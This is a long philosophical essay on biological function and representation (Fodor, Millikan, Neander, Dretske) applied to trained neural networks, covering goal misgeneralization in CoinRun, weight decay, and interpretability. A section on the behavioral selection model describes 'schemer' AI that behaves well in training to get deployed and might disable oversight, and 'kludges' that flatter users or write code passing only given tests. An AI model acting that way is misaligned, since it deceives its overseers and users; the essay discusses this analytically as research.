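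That is true, but it is a weak objection. The theory specifies what sort of fact would settle the question, and biologists have to study bears to find it. A doctor can't learn from the definition of "cause" whether smoking or stained fingers causes lung cancer, and nobody considers that a fault in the definition. The causal reply seems to me enough to defeat the general attack on natural selection.

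Fodor also described properties that no experiment could separate. Every triangle has three sides, and every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, so nobody can change one property and keep the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if the two properties have different causal powers, one can contribute to selection when the other doesn't. If they have the same causal powers, it is reasonable to count them as one property with two descriptions, and then there are not two properties for selection to distinguish. Having a heart and having a kidney, another of Fodor's examples, clearly have different causal powers, because hearts and kidneys do different things even if every animal with one also has the other.

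### Causes in a chain

The causal reply is less successful with the frog than with the toy. The green colour did nothing to get the balls through the holes, but both properties of the flies contributed to the selection of the frog's detector. Being small, dark and moving made the detector respond, and being nutritious made the response worthwhile. Ancestral frogs wouldn't have snapped at the flies if they had been large and pale, and snapping would have wasted effort if the flies had contained no food. The question of which property was the cause therefore has no single answer.

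Neander showed that this happens even without a detector. Suppose a gene in antelopes changes the shape of their haemoglobin, which increases their uptake of oxygen. They can then graze on higher ground, where the pasture is richer, so they are healthier and have more young. Selection favoured the gene because of every step in this chain.

Effects that always occur together cause little trouble for telling functions from accidents. One can say that the function of the haemoglobin's shape is to increase oxygen uptake and thereby improve grazing, just as hearts pump blood and thereby deliver oxygen. The steps are compatible, and none of them is an accident. Accepting that a function may have several correct descriptions is therefore a reasonable response to Fodor for hearts or haemoglobin. It is much less satisfactory for what a frog's brain represents, because whether the frog has made a mistake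 depends on which description is used.

Millikan's answer depends on what the system that uses the detector's signal needs. The frog's prey-catching system has the function of feeding the frog, and in the past it did so only when there was food where the frog snapped. On her theory, the signal means that there is frog food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, tests this answer on dragonflies. A dragonfly has a set of neurons that fire only when a small target moves in a certain direction across part of its field of view. When they fire, the dragonfly changes course, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. If we assume that it eats only mosquitoes, what the firing represents is unclear in two ways. It could represent different stages of one causal path, such as the mosquito or the pattern of light that the mosquito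 casts on the dragonfly's eye, which Artiga calls *horizontal* indeterminacy. It could also represent different properties of the mosquito, such as being an insect, being small or being nutritious, which he calls *vertical* indeterminacy.

Artiga thinks Millikan's account solves the horizontal problem, because a pattern of light doesn't feed a dragonfly. To the objection that the dragonfly would never find a mosquito without the light, he replies by taking the neurons' firing as given and asking what else had to be true for the hunt to succeed. The vertical problem remains, though, because the hunt succeeded only if the target was nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous. Saying that the neurons represent all of these properties at once would give a definite answer, but no scientist studying dragonflies would recognise it.

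Another difficulty comes from Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to see it. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the kimu that climb survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's response means that there are fewer snorf in that direction. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a group of them to reach a red flag.

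Neander instead looks at what the visual system was selected to respond to. The kimu's visual system responds to red, so it represents red. A frog's visual system can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for detecting them. It represents something small, dark and moving. On this account, the frog can still make mistakes. Frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

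Millikan accepts the odd result about the kimu, and I doubt that any further fact about their ancestors would settle the dispute. Her theory identifies what had to be true for the response to benefit the kimu, while Neander's identifies what triggers it. Both are facts about the history of selection, and both are useful to know, but it would be a mistake to infer one from the other.

### The coin at the end of the level

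The same distinction applies to systems trained by reinforcement learning. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

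Counting coins alone can hide this result, because an agent can get coins without looking for them. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in about 59% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent probably picked up most of its coins in passing.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues something other than what training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin example to explain the term and distinguishes it from *misspecification*, in which the goal people gave the system was a poor substitute for what they wanted. The reward in CoinRun was correct, so the agent's failure there was not due to misspecification.

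The experiment separates two questions:

- What did training reward?
- What did the network come to respond to?

We can answer the first question from the game's program, which gave a reward for the coin and not for the wall. Reward therefore depended on the coin, even though the coin and the wall were always together in the training levels. This is the same as the causal reply to Fodor. Answering the second question requires tests on levels where the coin and the wall are in different places.

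Those tests gave different results for different parts of the same system. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the critic seemed to assign high value to the wall. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An actor heading for the wall should have stopped there, but the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor and critic had trained together on the same levels with the same reward, and neither had come to respond to the coin.

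Moving right is unlike the green colour in Sober's toy, because it was how the agent got to the coin. If training strengthened this tendency because it led to reward, it is more like the frog's response to small, dark, moving things, which was a means of getting food. An experiment with keys and chests shows the same thing more clearly. Agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

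Touching the wall earned nothing, but the wall was a perfectly reliable sign that reward was near, and a critic that responded to it made accurate estimates. A successful mechanism can therefore respond to something that contributes nothing to success. This makes the wall a weaker match for the green colour than it first seems, because Sober's question is about the mechanism's own properties, such as responding to walls, and not about whether the walls contribute to success.

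If training gives the parts of a network functions, the agent's failure on the test levels needn't be a malfunction. Moving right led to the coin in training only because the coin was on the right, just as snapping leads to food only where small, dark, moving things are edible. A frog that fills its stomach with pellets has a working detector but is in the wrong surroundings.

Sometimes even the first question has no clear answer. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward was compatible with either.

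Langosco and colleagues compare these cases to attempts to infer someone's goals from behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so, as with the triangles, no observation could reveal the change. But wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end of the level call for different behaviour once the coin moves, so an experiment can distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the second situation *goal-environment ambiguity* and proves that training an agent in such an environment can lead to goal misgeneralization.

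### When the two goals rarely come apart

If the coin is always at the end of the training levels, the goals of getting the coin and reaching the end are perfectly correlated, and a few exceptions can make a large difference. In CoinRun, goal misgeneralization became much less common when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in the test levels.

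But Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that exceptions can also be too rare to help. Suppose that an agent can score between 0 and 1 on each level, and that the rewarded goal and its substitute call for different behaviour on a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training never finds exactly the best agent, so suppose it can end with any agent whose average loss is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it can end with an agent that pursues the substitute.

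This proves only that such an agent is possible, so the researchers also trained agents to see how often separating levels had to occur. In one maze, the agent was a mouse and the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was somewhere else in about 10% of the levels. The threshold was also about 10% in a version of the keys and chests task, but only about 1% in a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

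Abdel Sadek and colleagues then replaced the fixed mix of levels with a program that searches for levels where the agent has high *regret*, meaning that it scores far below the best possible. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program trains it on more of those levels. The most advanced version was given the best possible score for each level, and it worked at every proportion of separating levels above zero that the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. With no separating levels, the method worked only if the program could create them by editing ordinary ones. Versions that have to estimate the best possible score can do worse than ordinary training, as one did in the keys and chests task.

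All these methods need a correct reward on the levels that separate the effects. They would help with the coin, because the game's rule already determines that reward. For the red line and the yellow gem, somebody would first have to decide which one the agent was supposed to find.

### Which feature the agent learns

When two features always occur together in training, the reward can't determine which one an agent learns to pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what does determine this. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then gave each agent 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, even though training had placed no direct constraint on them.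 For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs set aside for testing.

Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour. Agents also kept valuing the features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than they would have otherwise.

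Brown and Young explain much of this with a simple model, in which an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a red cross raises that sum to a fixed level, but many combinations of values for "red" and "cross" would reach it. The perfectly correlated beaks posed the same problem, because only the sum of the gradients was known. In the model, how the value is divided between the two features depends on how readily the network learns each one and on how much value each had before training.

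In a simplified version, the fixed level is 4 and the network learns every feature equally readily. An agent trained only on red crosses ends up with 2 for "red" and 2 for "cross". An agent trained first on blue crosses starts the second stage with 2 for "blue" and 2 for "cross". A red cross is already worth 2 to it, so training on red crosses adds only 1 each to "red" and "cross", giving 1 for "red" and 3 for "cross", while "blue" stays at 2. Both agents value red crosses at 4, but only the second will go after a blue ring.

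The order of training mattered less than this example may suggest. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young used only one kind of network and one training method, and trained one agent for each training history. Shape may not influence choices more than color does in other settings, since the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines usually chose the yellow gem.

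## Whether training gives a network's parts functions

A heart has its function because of what earlier hearts did, but a neural network has no such ancestors. If any part of a trained network has a function, it must be because of how training changed the network's weights.

### One step of training

Take a made-up network with two inputs and two weights, whose prediction is

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

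The weights start at 0.2 and 0.7, by chance. The only training example has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 1. The network predicts 0.2, so it is off by 0.8. If the loss $L$ is half the squared error, it starts at 0.32, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (\hat{y}-1)\,x_1 = -0.8 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (\hat{y}-1)\,x_2 = 0$$

With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.08. After many more steps, the first weight is very close to 1. The second weight stays at 0.7 throughout.

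The first weight has its final value because of its effect on the prediction. If the correct answer had been 0, the same rule would have lowered the weight from 0.2 to 0.1. If the weight had not affected the prediction, it would have stayed at 0.2. The second weight had no effect on the prediction because its input was always zero, so its value is due to chance.

Suppose the trained network receives the input (0, 1), and the right answer happens to be 0.7. The second weight produces that answer, and removing the weight would make the network perform worse. But the weight produces the answer by accident, since producing it doesn't explain why the weight is 0.7.

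### What weight decay removes

The result is different if the engineer adds a penalty on large weights. An *L2 penalty* adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the loss, which in this simple kind of training has the same effect as weight decay. With $\lambda$ equal to 0.1, the weights change as follows:

| | Start | After one step | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.7) | (1, 0.7) |
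| With the penalty | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.59, 0.665) | (0.909, 0) |

The second weight now shrinks by 5% at every step and is about 0.004 after a hundred steps. The first weight settles at 1/1.1, or about 0.909, where the pull of the penalty balances the push from the remaining error.

The same balance holds for every weight at a *stationary point*, which is a setting of the weights where the loss and penalty together have a gradient of zero. At such a point,

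$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + \lambda w_i = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\lambda w_i$$

If someone now shrinks $w_i$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the weight changes by $-\varepsilon w_i$, and the loss on the data changes by about

$$-\varepsilon w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \varepsilon\lambda w_i^2$$

This is positive for any non-zero weight, so shrinking such a weight slightly would make the network's predictions on the training data worse. In the example, shrinking the first weight by 1%, to 0.9, raises the data loss from about 0.0041 to 0.005. The calculation also covers circuits, because it works for a group of weights that shrink together by the same fraction. The sum of their squares times $\lambda$ then replaces $\lambda w_i^2$.

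This is close to what an etiological theory requires. The penalty continually shrinks the weight towards zero, and the weight keeps its value because its effect on the predictions counteracts the penalty. Griffiths suggested that an unused trait keeps its function only for the time it would take to start degenerating. That period is easy to calculate for a weight. Here, a weight that contributes nothing halves in about 14 steps.

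The result has limits, however:

- Large networks rarely reach a stationary point. Engineers stop training when further improvement isn't worth the cost, so a useless weight may not have had time to disappear.
- Many networks rescale their activations to a standard size at each layer. Shrinking all the weights that feed into such a step by the same fraction changes nothing, so these weights have no stationary point at which they are not all zero. Training with a penalty never settles.
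- The result concerns slight shrinking. Removing a weight altogether could still, in principle, improve the predictions.
- It shows that a weight helps with the training data, but not how. A weight that helps the network to memorise one misprint would also qualify.

### Whether this is selection

Several writers describe training as a form of selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares a network's random starting weights to the variation in a population, and gradient descent to a force that strengthens useful patterns of weights and weakens the others. In stochastic gradient descent, the usual version, each step uses a random sample of the data. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) classes this method as selection acting on a network's parameters, and notes that minimising a loss $L$ is equivalent to maximising a fitness of $-L$.

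Renaming the loss doesn't give training a population of competing variants, though. When stripes spread among zebras, striped zebras outbred plain ones. Ordinary training has only one network, and each new set of weights overwrites the last.

There is also no obvious copying. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, asks whether learning in general is selection, and takes a definition from David Hull, Rodney Langman and Sigrid Glenn. On this definition, things must copy themselves repeatedly, with variations, and their dealings with their surroundings must cause some to leave more copies than others. Without copying, Kingsbury holds, there is only sorting, as with rocks on a beach. One thing is a copy of another only if:

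- they have some properties in common;
- the original causes the copy to exist;
- the copy would lack some of those properties if the original had lacked them.

Kingsbury grants that these conditions are too weak on their own. For example, last week's food may give someone the energy to find this week's food, but this week's food isn't a copy of last week's.

Treating each version of a network as a copy of the previous version, with small changes, would satisfy the three conditions but not the full definition. The definition requires some versions to outbreed others, and none would, because each version would have exactly one offspring.

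The changes are also directed, unlike mutations. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* considers this objection and answers that including biased search "seems to do little harm". A more substantial answer comes from *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020), which compares gradient descent with a procedure that changes the weights at random. The procedure keeps every change that lowers the loss, and it keeps a harmful change with a probability that falls as the harm increases. If the random changes are small, with a typical size of $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how strictly the procedure rejects harmful ones, then on average the weights move exactly as they would under gradient descent with a learning rate of

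$$\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}$$

The 2 appears because about half of all small changes are harmful, and the procedure rejects only those. The procedure never calculates a gradient and needs only one network. Blind variation can therefore follow the same path, on average, as directed change and reach the same result.

They still have different histories, which is what matters to an etiological theory. The random procedure tries out real alternatives and rejects some of them, whereas in gradient descent the alternatives exist only in a calculation of what a slightly larger weight would do. In this respect gradient descent is more like Wright's engineer, who put a button on the dashboard because of what it would do, than like natural selection. Nobody doubts that the button has a function, so the difference is a reason to hesitate over the word "selection" but not much of a reason to deny that the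 network's parts have functions.

### Functions without copies

Garson's theory doesn't require copying, but it does require a population whose members affect one another's chances of persisting. The made-up network doesn't meet this condition. Although its first weight outlasts its second, the second decays to zero whatever the first does.

Other networks can meet the condition. Suppose two routes carry the same signal from input to output, each through two successive weights, and the signal on the second route is 10% weaker. Let the correct answer again be 1, the stronger signal 1 and the penalty 0.1. Both routes grow at first because both reduce the error. The stronger route stops growing only when the error has fallen to 0.1. At that point, the error's push on the weaker route's weights is 0.09 times their size and the penalty's pull toward zero is 0.1 times their size, so the weaker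 route shrinks until it is gone. Without the stronger route, it would have survived, and the error would have settled at about 0.11.

The two routes therefore compete. They are of the same type, and each reduces an error that drives the other's growth. That seems to satisfy Garson's definition of a population, provided that an error can count as a resource. (The same worry arose about water in the case of the ice crystals in the freezer.) But it would be strange if the stronger route had a function only because it once had a competitor. In a network without the weaker route, it would do the same thing and survive for the same reason. Competition affects which structures remain, but it doesn't seem to give them their functions.

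The philosopher Fred Dretske offered an account that does not require a part to have rivals. Butlin (2022) explains it in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. When the bird pecks at some and finds them good to eat, it forms a connection between that state and pecking. Learning has thus recruited the state to control what the bird does, partly because the state occurs when red pellets are there. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets.

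Butlin applies this account to AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity comes to occur mainly with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training tends to preserve the weights through which the pattern raises the probability of the label "panda". If this is right, AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because an artificial thing can't be a product of learning. Trained networks seem to be a counterexample, since people build them and they also learn.

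Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that Dretske's learning period presupposes too much, because a system must already have the right causal organisation for responding to an indicator before it can acquire the function of doing so. The objection may be serious for Wu's question of how any physical system first comes to have representations, but it is less of a problem for an account of functions. A mutant male's killer sperm had their effect before killing was their function, and a pattern in AlexNet can likewise affect the output before training keeps it for that effect. Engineers supply the layers and the rule for changing weights, but neither contains a panda detector.

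Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, includes learning more directly. As Butlin explains, Shea lists processes that can give things functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than looking for a single condition that admits hearts and excludes leaking hoses. Each of these two processes can *stabilise* a feature, which means that the feature persists because of its effects. Shea groups them because both build complex systems that can bring about the same result in varying conditions. The leak in the hose has no history of a process that builds such systems.

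Butlin uses Shea's idea to describe what natural selection and learning have in common. An environment provides inputs, and something with changeable features (a population or a network) responds with outputs. Feedback on the outputs then determines which features last. A feature's function is whatever it did that caused it to last.

This is probably the most natural account of a trained network's functions. Butlin writes that training preserves combinations of weights with the right effects and modifies those with the wrong ones. But in the made-up network without a penalty, training also preserved the second weight, which had no effects. So a part's survival is evidence of stabilisation only if something would otherwise have removed or changed the part, such as a penalty or further training examples that use it. Those examples would change the part if its effects were harmful.

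### Functions from the designer

A network's parts might instead have what Millikan calls derived functions, which come from the mechanism that produced them. Engineers build a training procedure for a purpose, such as making a program that recognises pandas. The parts it produces could derive their functions from that purpose, even if no engineer has ever thought about those parts.

This account differs from Shea's when the training procedure does something its designers didn't intend. Suppose a typing error in the code makes training reward rude answers instead of polite ones. Training would then strengthen circuits because they produce rudeness. Shea's account implies that producing rudeness is their function, whereas on the derived account their function is presumably to produce politeness, so they are all defective.

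Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about animals. Artiga (2010), in *Learning and Selection Processes*, describes two mice. Frederick falls ill after eating a leaf of aconite, a poisonous plant, and learns to avoid aconite. Natasha falls ill after eating blackberries that acid rain had contaminated that morning, and learns to avoid blackberries, the most nutritious fruit in her diet. Both mice learned in the same way, yet Natasha seems to have learned the wrong thing. Carolyn Price used cases like this to argue that learning can't create the relevant functions by itself. If it did, both mice would have acquired a new habit with a new function, and neither would have made a mistake. So the mistake must depend on what this kind of learning evolved to do.

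Artiga thinks both sides can be right. Some learning is selection and creates direct functions, and the same learning also carries out a more general function that evolution gave the mouse. The rude circuits fit this description well, because they do what training kept them for even though training failed to do what its designers intended. Stating both facts is more informative than choosing between them, as long as it is clear which function each one concerns.

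The derived account has its own problem with accidents. A training procedure produces everything that changes during training, including by-products, so if whatever it produces inherits the function of doing the task, by-products inherit it too. On Shea's account, a part's function at least depends on whether its effects are the reason it lasted.

Kingsbury raises a problem about parts and wholes that applies to both accounts. A can-opener has a blade for cutting, a cog for turning the blade and a handle for turning the cog. If parts from other devices had come together this way by accident, the result would open cans, but opening cans would not be its function. So a circuit doesn't necessarily have a function even if every weight in it has one. For the circuit to have a function, training must have kept the weights for what they do together. Gradient descent often keeps weights for this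 reason, since the gradient for each weight depends on the current values of the others. In a route through two weights, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other's value.

### Rewards and right answers

Kingsbury concludes that some learning is selection but much of it isn't. The best example of learning by selection is trial and error, as when a pigeon learns to peck a button that releases food. Reading in a book that Paris is the capital of France is a poor example, because the reader doesn't first try other answers and find that they work less well.

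Machine learning has counterparts to both. In *supervised learning*, each training example comes with the right answer, such as the labels on AlexNet's pictures. Pre-training a language model is very similar, because the text itself supplies the right next word. In reinforcement learning, the system can't tell from the reward which action would have been best.

Butlin argues that supervised learning and reinforcement learning both give functions to a network's parts, but that only reinforcement learning gives goals to the system as a whole. This is because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output leads to later. The label AlexNet gives one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas a move in a video game that earns nothing now may lead to a large reward later.

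A common method, *Q-learning*, shows how training can take account of this. The system keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action it calculates an error,

$$R + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an action earns nothing but leads to a situation where the best action has a value of 10. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the system's present estimate for the first action is 4, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate rises. Repeated many times, this passes credit back from a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible.

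Two of Butlin's test cases show how much this view depends on history. One is a network trained by supervised learning to imitate every move of a game-playing agent. It behaves just like the agent, but Butlin denies that it has goals, because its own training did not depend on the moves' outcomes. The other is a system that can no longer learn because its training has ended. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because its actions come from the right sort of training, but *Discovering Agents* generally would not count it as one.

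On Butlin's view, a language model that has only been pre-trained is not an agent either. Its outputs during pre-training never affected its inputs, so training can't have taught it to choose a word because of what it could write next. The argument holds for outputs but not for internal parts. In a *transformer*, the usual design for language models, activity at one word feeds into the predictions for later words, and the gradient includes those effects. Training can therefore keep a part that doesn't help predict the next word but does help predict a word twenty places later.

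Supervised and reinforcement learning also differ less than their names suggest. Rothschild (2026) argues in *The New Associationism* that reinforcement learning in deep networks works by setting up supervised problems. In chess, for example, a network learns to predict how promising a position is, and later positions or the final result provide the "right answer". The computer then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, as it would if the network were learning to classify pictures. This supports the view that parts get functions in the same way in both kinds of training. Butlin's distinction still holds, because the answers in supervised learning come from a fixed set of labels, while those in reinforcement learning depend on what happened after the system acted. So a part of a game-playing network can have the function of getting a key in order to open a chest later, but a part of AlexNet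 can't have a function like this because there are no later events for it to concern.

### What a language model's parts are for

A language model's pre-training loss depends only on text, which raises the further question of whether one of the model's parts could have the function of carrying information about the world that the text describes.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that training gives a network's parts functions. On their view, an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gave it the function of doing so. They think a language model can meet the first condition through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts can be about it because we learned about it from people who learned about it from others. A model trained on human writing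 can get information about uranium in the same way.

They also argue that giving a model senses would not be enough. They imagine a model that learns to predict the next moment in recordings from devices that capture everything their wearers see, hear, feel and do. It would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still only be predicting what comes next in a recording.

The history is harder to supply. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the best candidates are models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer. If people prefer true answers, this training can keep an internal state because it carries information about the facts. But people can only mark down the errors they notice. Where raters share a mistaken belief, training will favour a state that matches the belief,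 so the state's function may be to track what raters think, which matches the truth only where they know it.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* examines a popular kind of evidence that models represent the world. When researchers gave several language models the names of colours, they found a modest but significant tendency for the names of similar colours to produce similar patterns of activity. In other models, activity along one direction put events roughly in order of their dates. These patterns may be there because they match the world, but the findings alone don't establish that.

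But the match could be a coincidence, since almost any two structures match in some way. It could also be a by-product of a different match. People write about red and orange in similar ways, so a model that matched only how people write would also match the colours to some extent. The paper therefore requires that the system use the match, and that the match help explain the system's success at a task. A rat's *place cells* meet this standard if the rat finds a short route home because connections between the cells reflect distances between places. It isn't obvious what task a match with colours would help a text-only model do, though the paper treats it as a real possibility that there is one.

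Training history can help specify what counts as success. In pre-training, success is giving a high probability to the next word. If people had always written about colours as though blue were close to orange, training would have produced a model whose activity matched their writing and not the colours. So pre-training directly favours a match with the writing. It may also have favoured a match with the colours, but only where that helped predict the writing. The activity could then have both functions, just as a change in antelope haemoglobin can be for taking up oxygen and thereby for better grazing. But as with the frog's flies, this leaves open whether the activity represents the writing or the colours.

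### Selecting behaviour and getting motives

The same approach can apply to an AI system's motives. In Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's *behavioral selection model*, a *cognitive pattern* is anything inside a system that influences its actions, such as a motive or a habit. The model's central principle is that training favours a pattern when the behaviour it causes gets that pattern selected. Predicting which patterns will influence a system after training therefore means identifying those that do most, through the actions they cause during training, to bring about their own survival.

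Very different patterns can do well by this standard:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* wants something else, such as power in the long run, and behaves well in training because that will get it into use.
- A *kludge* is a collection of narrower motives that each paid off in training, such as flattering the user or writing code that passes only the given tests.

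In the ideal case, all three patterns cause the same behaviour during training, whichever behaviour training selects most strongly. If these patterns have functions, they have the same one, so knowing it doesn't tell us which motive a system has. One of the people who proposed the model has since stressed that the motive matters a great deal, because once in use, a schemer might disable human oversight, whereas a kludge would be unlikely to carry out an ambitious plan unlike anything in its training. As with goal misgeneralization, the difference appears only when circumstances change.

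Like Boorse's leak, the schemer lasts because of its effect on the people who could get rid of it, since its good behaviour gives its trainers no reason to change it. The segregation distorter gene is perhaps a closer match, since it spreads through the reproduction of the flies it harms. A theorist who requires a function to benefit the larger system could deny that scheming has one. But that would not affect how likely training is to produce scheming, which is what Mallen and Shlegeris want to predict.

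The model may leave out important causes of motives. Oliver Habryka objected that it ignores what a system concludes by reflecting on its own aims. The model's author accepted this and added that reflection might be the main cause. The model also leaves out culture. Many human motives come from other people rather than from what selection favoured in our ancestors, and AI systems that share memories or messages could influence one another in the same way. A motive that began like this would have no function from training, even if training had given functions to all the mechanisms behind it.

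Selective breeding is in some ways a better comparison for this kind of training than natural selection. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by choosing which animals to keep and the conditions they lived in, much as engineers choose the text a model learns from and the behaviour that earns a reward. But a breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, and can only keep or reject a whole dog, with its ears, coat and temperament together, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss. Both methods still share the weakness of relying on behaviour. If a breeder keeps the puppies that are gentle in the yard, the resulting dogs may be gentle everywhere or only in the yard.

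## Accidents in trained networks

Training can give a part of a network a function by keeping it for what it does. But a finished network also contains things that training did not keep for any effect, and it can behave in ways that nothing in its training favoured. These accidents have several sources:

- A *leftover* is something that random initialisation put in the network and training never changed, such as the weight of 0.7 in the made-up network with one training example.
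- A by-product appears because training changed some weights for one effect, and the same weights also have other effects.
- A vestigial structure helped earlier in training and has since lost its use.
- A *measurement artefact* is a pattern that comes from the researcher's method, whatever the network has learned.

A leftover doesn't have to remain one. It acquires a function if training later starts to keep it for what it does.

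### What the final weights leave out

Saphra argues in The Gradient that researchers who examine only the finished network can easily mistake accidents for working parts. She points to similar cases in biology, where the human tailbone has lost its original use and much of our DNA has no effect on our bodies. She also gives a reason to expect vestigial structures in language models. Early in training, these models behave much like tables of which words tend to follow which, and they pick up more complex linguistic patterns only later. A structure that helped early on could remain in the trained model.

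The made-up network's weights ended at 1 and 0.7, but the 0.7 was a chance leftover from before training. Suppose a second network starts with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 and trains on two examples, one with input (1, 0) and answer 1, the other with input (0, 1) and answer 0.7. Its weights also end at 1 and 0.7. The two finished networks are identical, so no test of them could reveal that only the second network learned the 0.7.

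Researchers usually know more than this about a real network, such as whether its training included weight decay, and they can also ablate parts of it. But Saphra points out that such interventions put a network into conditions that may never have occurred in training, and that networks often behave erratically in such conditions. An odd result may come from the disturbance rather than the loss of what the part did.

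Even an accurate observation can have several explanations. In some language models, words that are closely linked in a sentence's grammar have similar internal representations. This might be because the model represents grammar, or because those words often occur together. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", for example, "football" and "match" are closely linked in grammar, but they also occur together much more often than "uncle" and "football" do. Saphra thinks the order of learning helps to decide between these explanations. Models learn short-range patterns first, and they learn long-range ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases, as one would expect if they represent grammar in layers.

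She asks only that researchers repeat their analysis on several *checkpoints*, copies of the network saved during training. She grants that watching training can't establish causes without interventions, and that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a neuron activates when a certain property is present. As an example of a possible vestigial structure, she told Quanta Magazine about neurons that respond to only one class of picture. That example depends on an experiment that changed training itself.

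### Interpretable features in random networks

If a pattern also appears in a network that has learned nothing, finding it in a trained network is no evidence that training favoured it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this check to a popular tool called a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

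$$\mathbf{x} \approx z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_m\mathbf{d}_m$$

Each $\mathbf{d}$ is a pattern across many neurons, and for any one input almost all the $z$ values are zero. Ideally, every pattern in the dictionary is a feature with a recognisable meaning. A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of patterns, so researchers have a language model describe each one from examples of text that activates it. A description scores highly if a language model can use it to predict which words activate the pattern.

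Heap and colleagues compared trained language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, to several random versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. As a control, they also ran the trained models but replaced each word with a new random vector every time it occurred.

The control scored close to chance, but the random networks scored much like the trained ones, especially among the larger models. So the score depends on each word entering the network in the same form every time, and hardly at all on what the network has learned. In one untrained network, for example, a pattern became active at the word "trainers". The automatic description referred to people who train others, but one of the texts that activated the pattern most was about running shoes.

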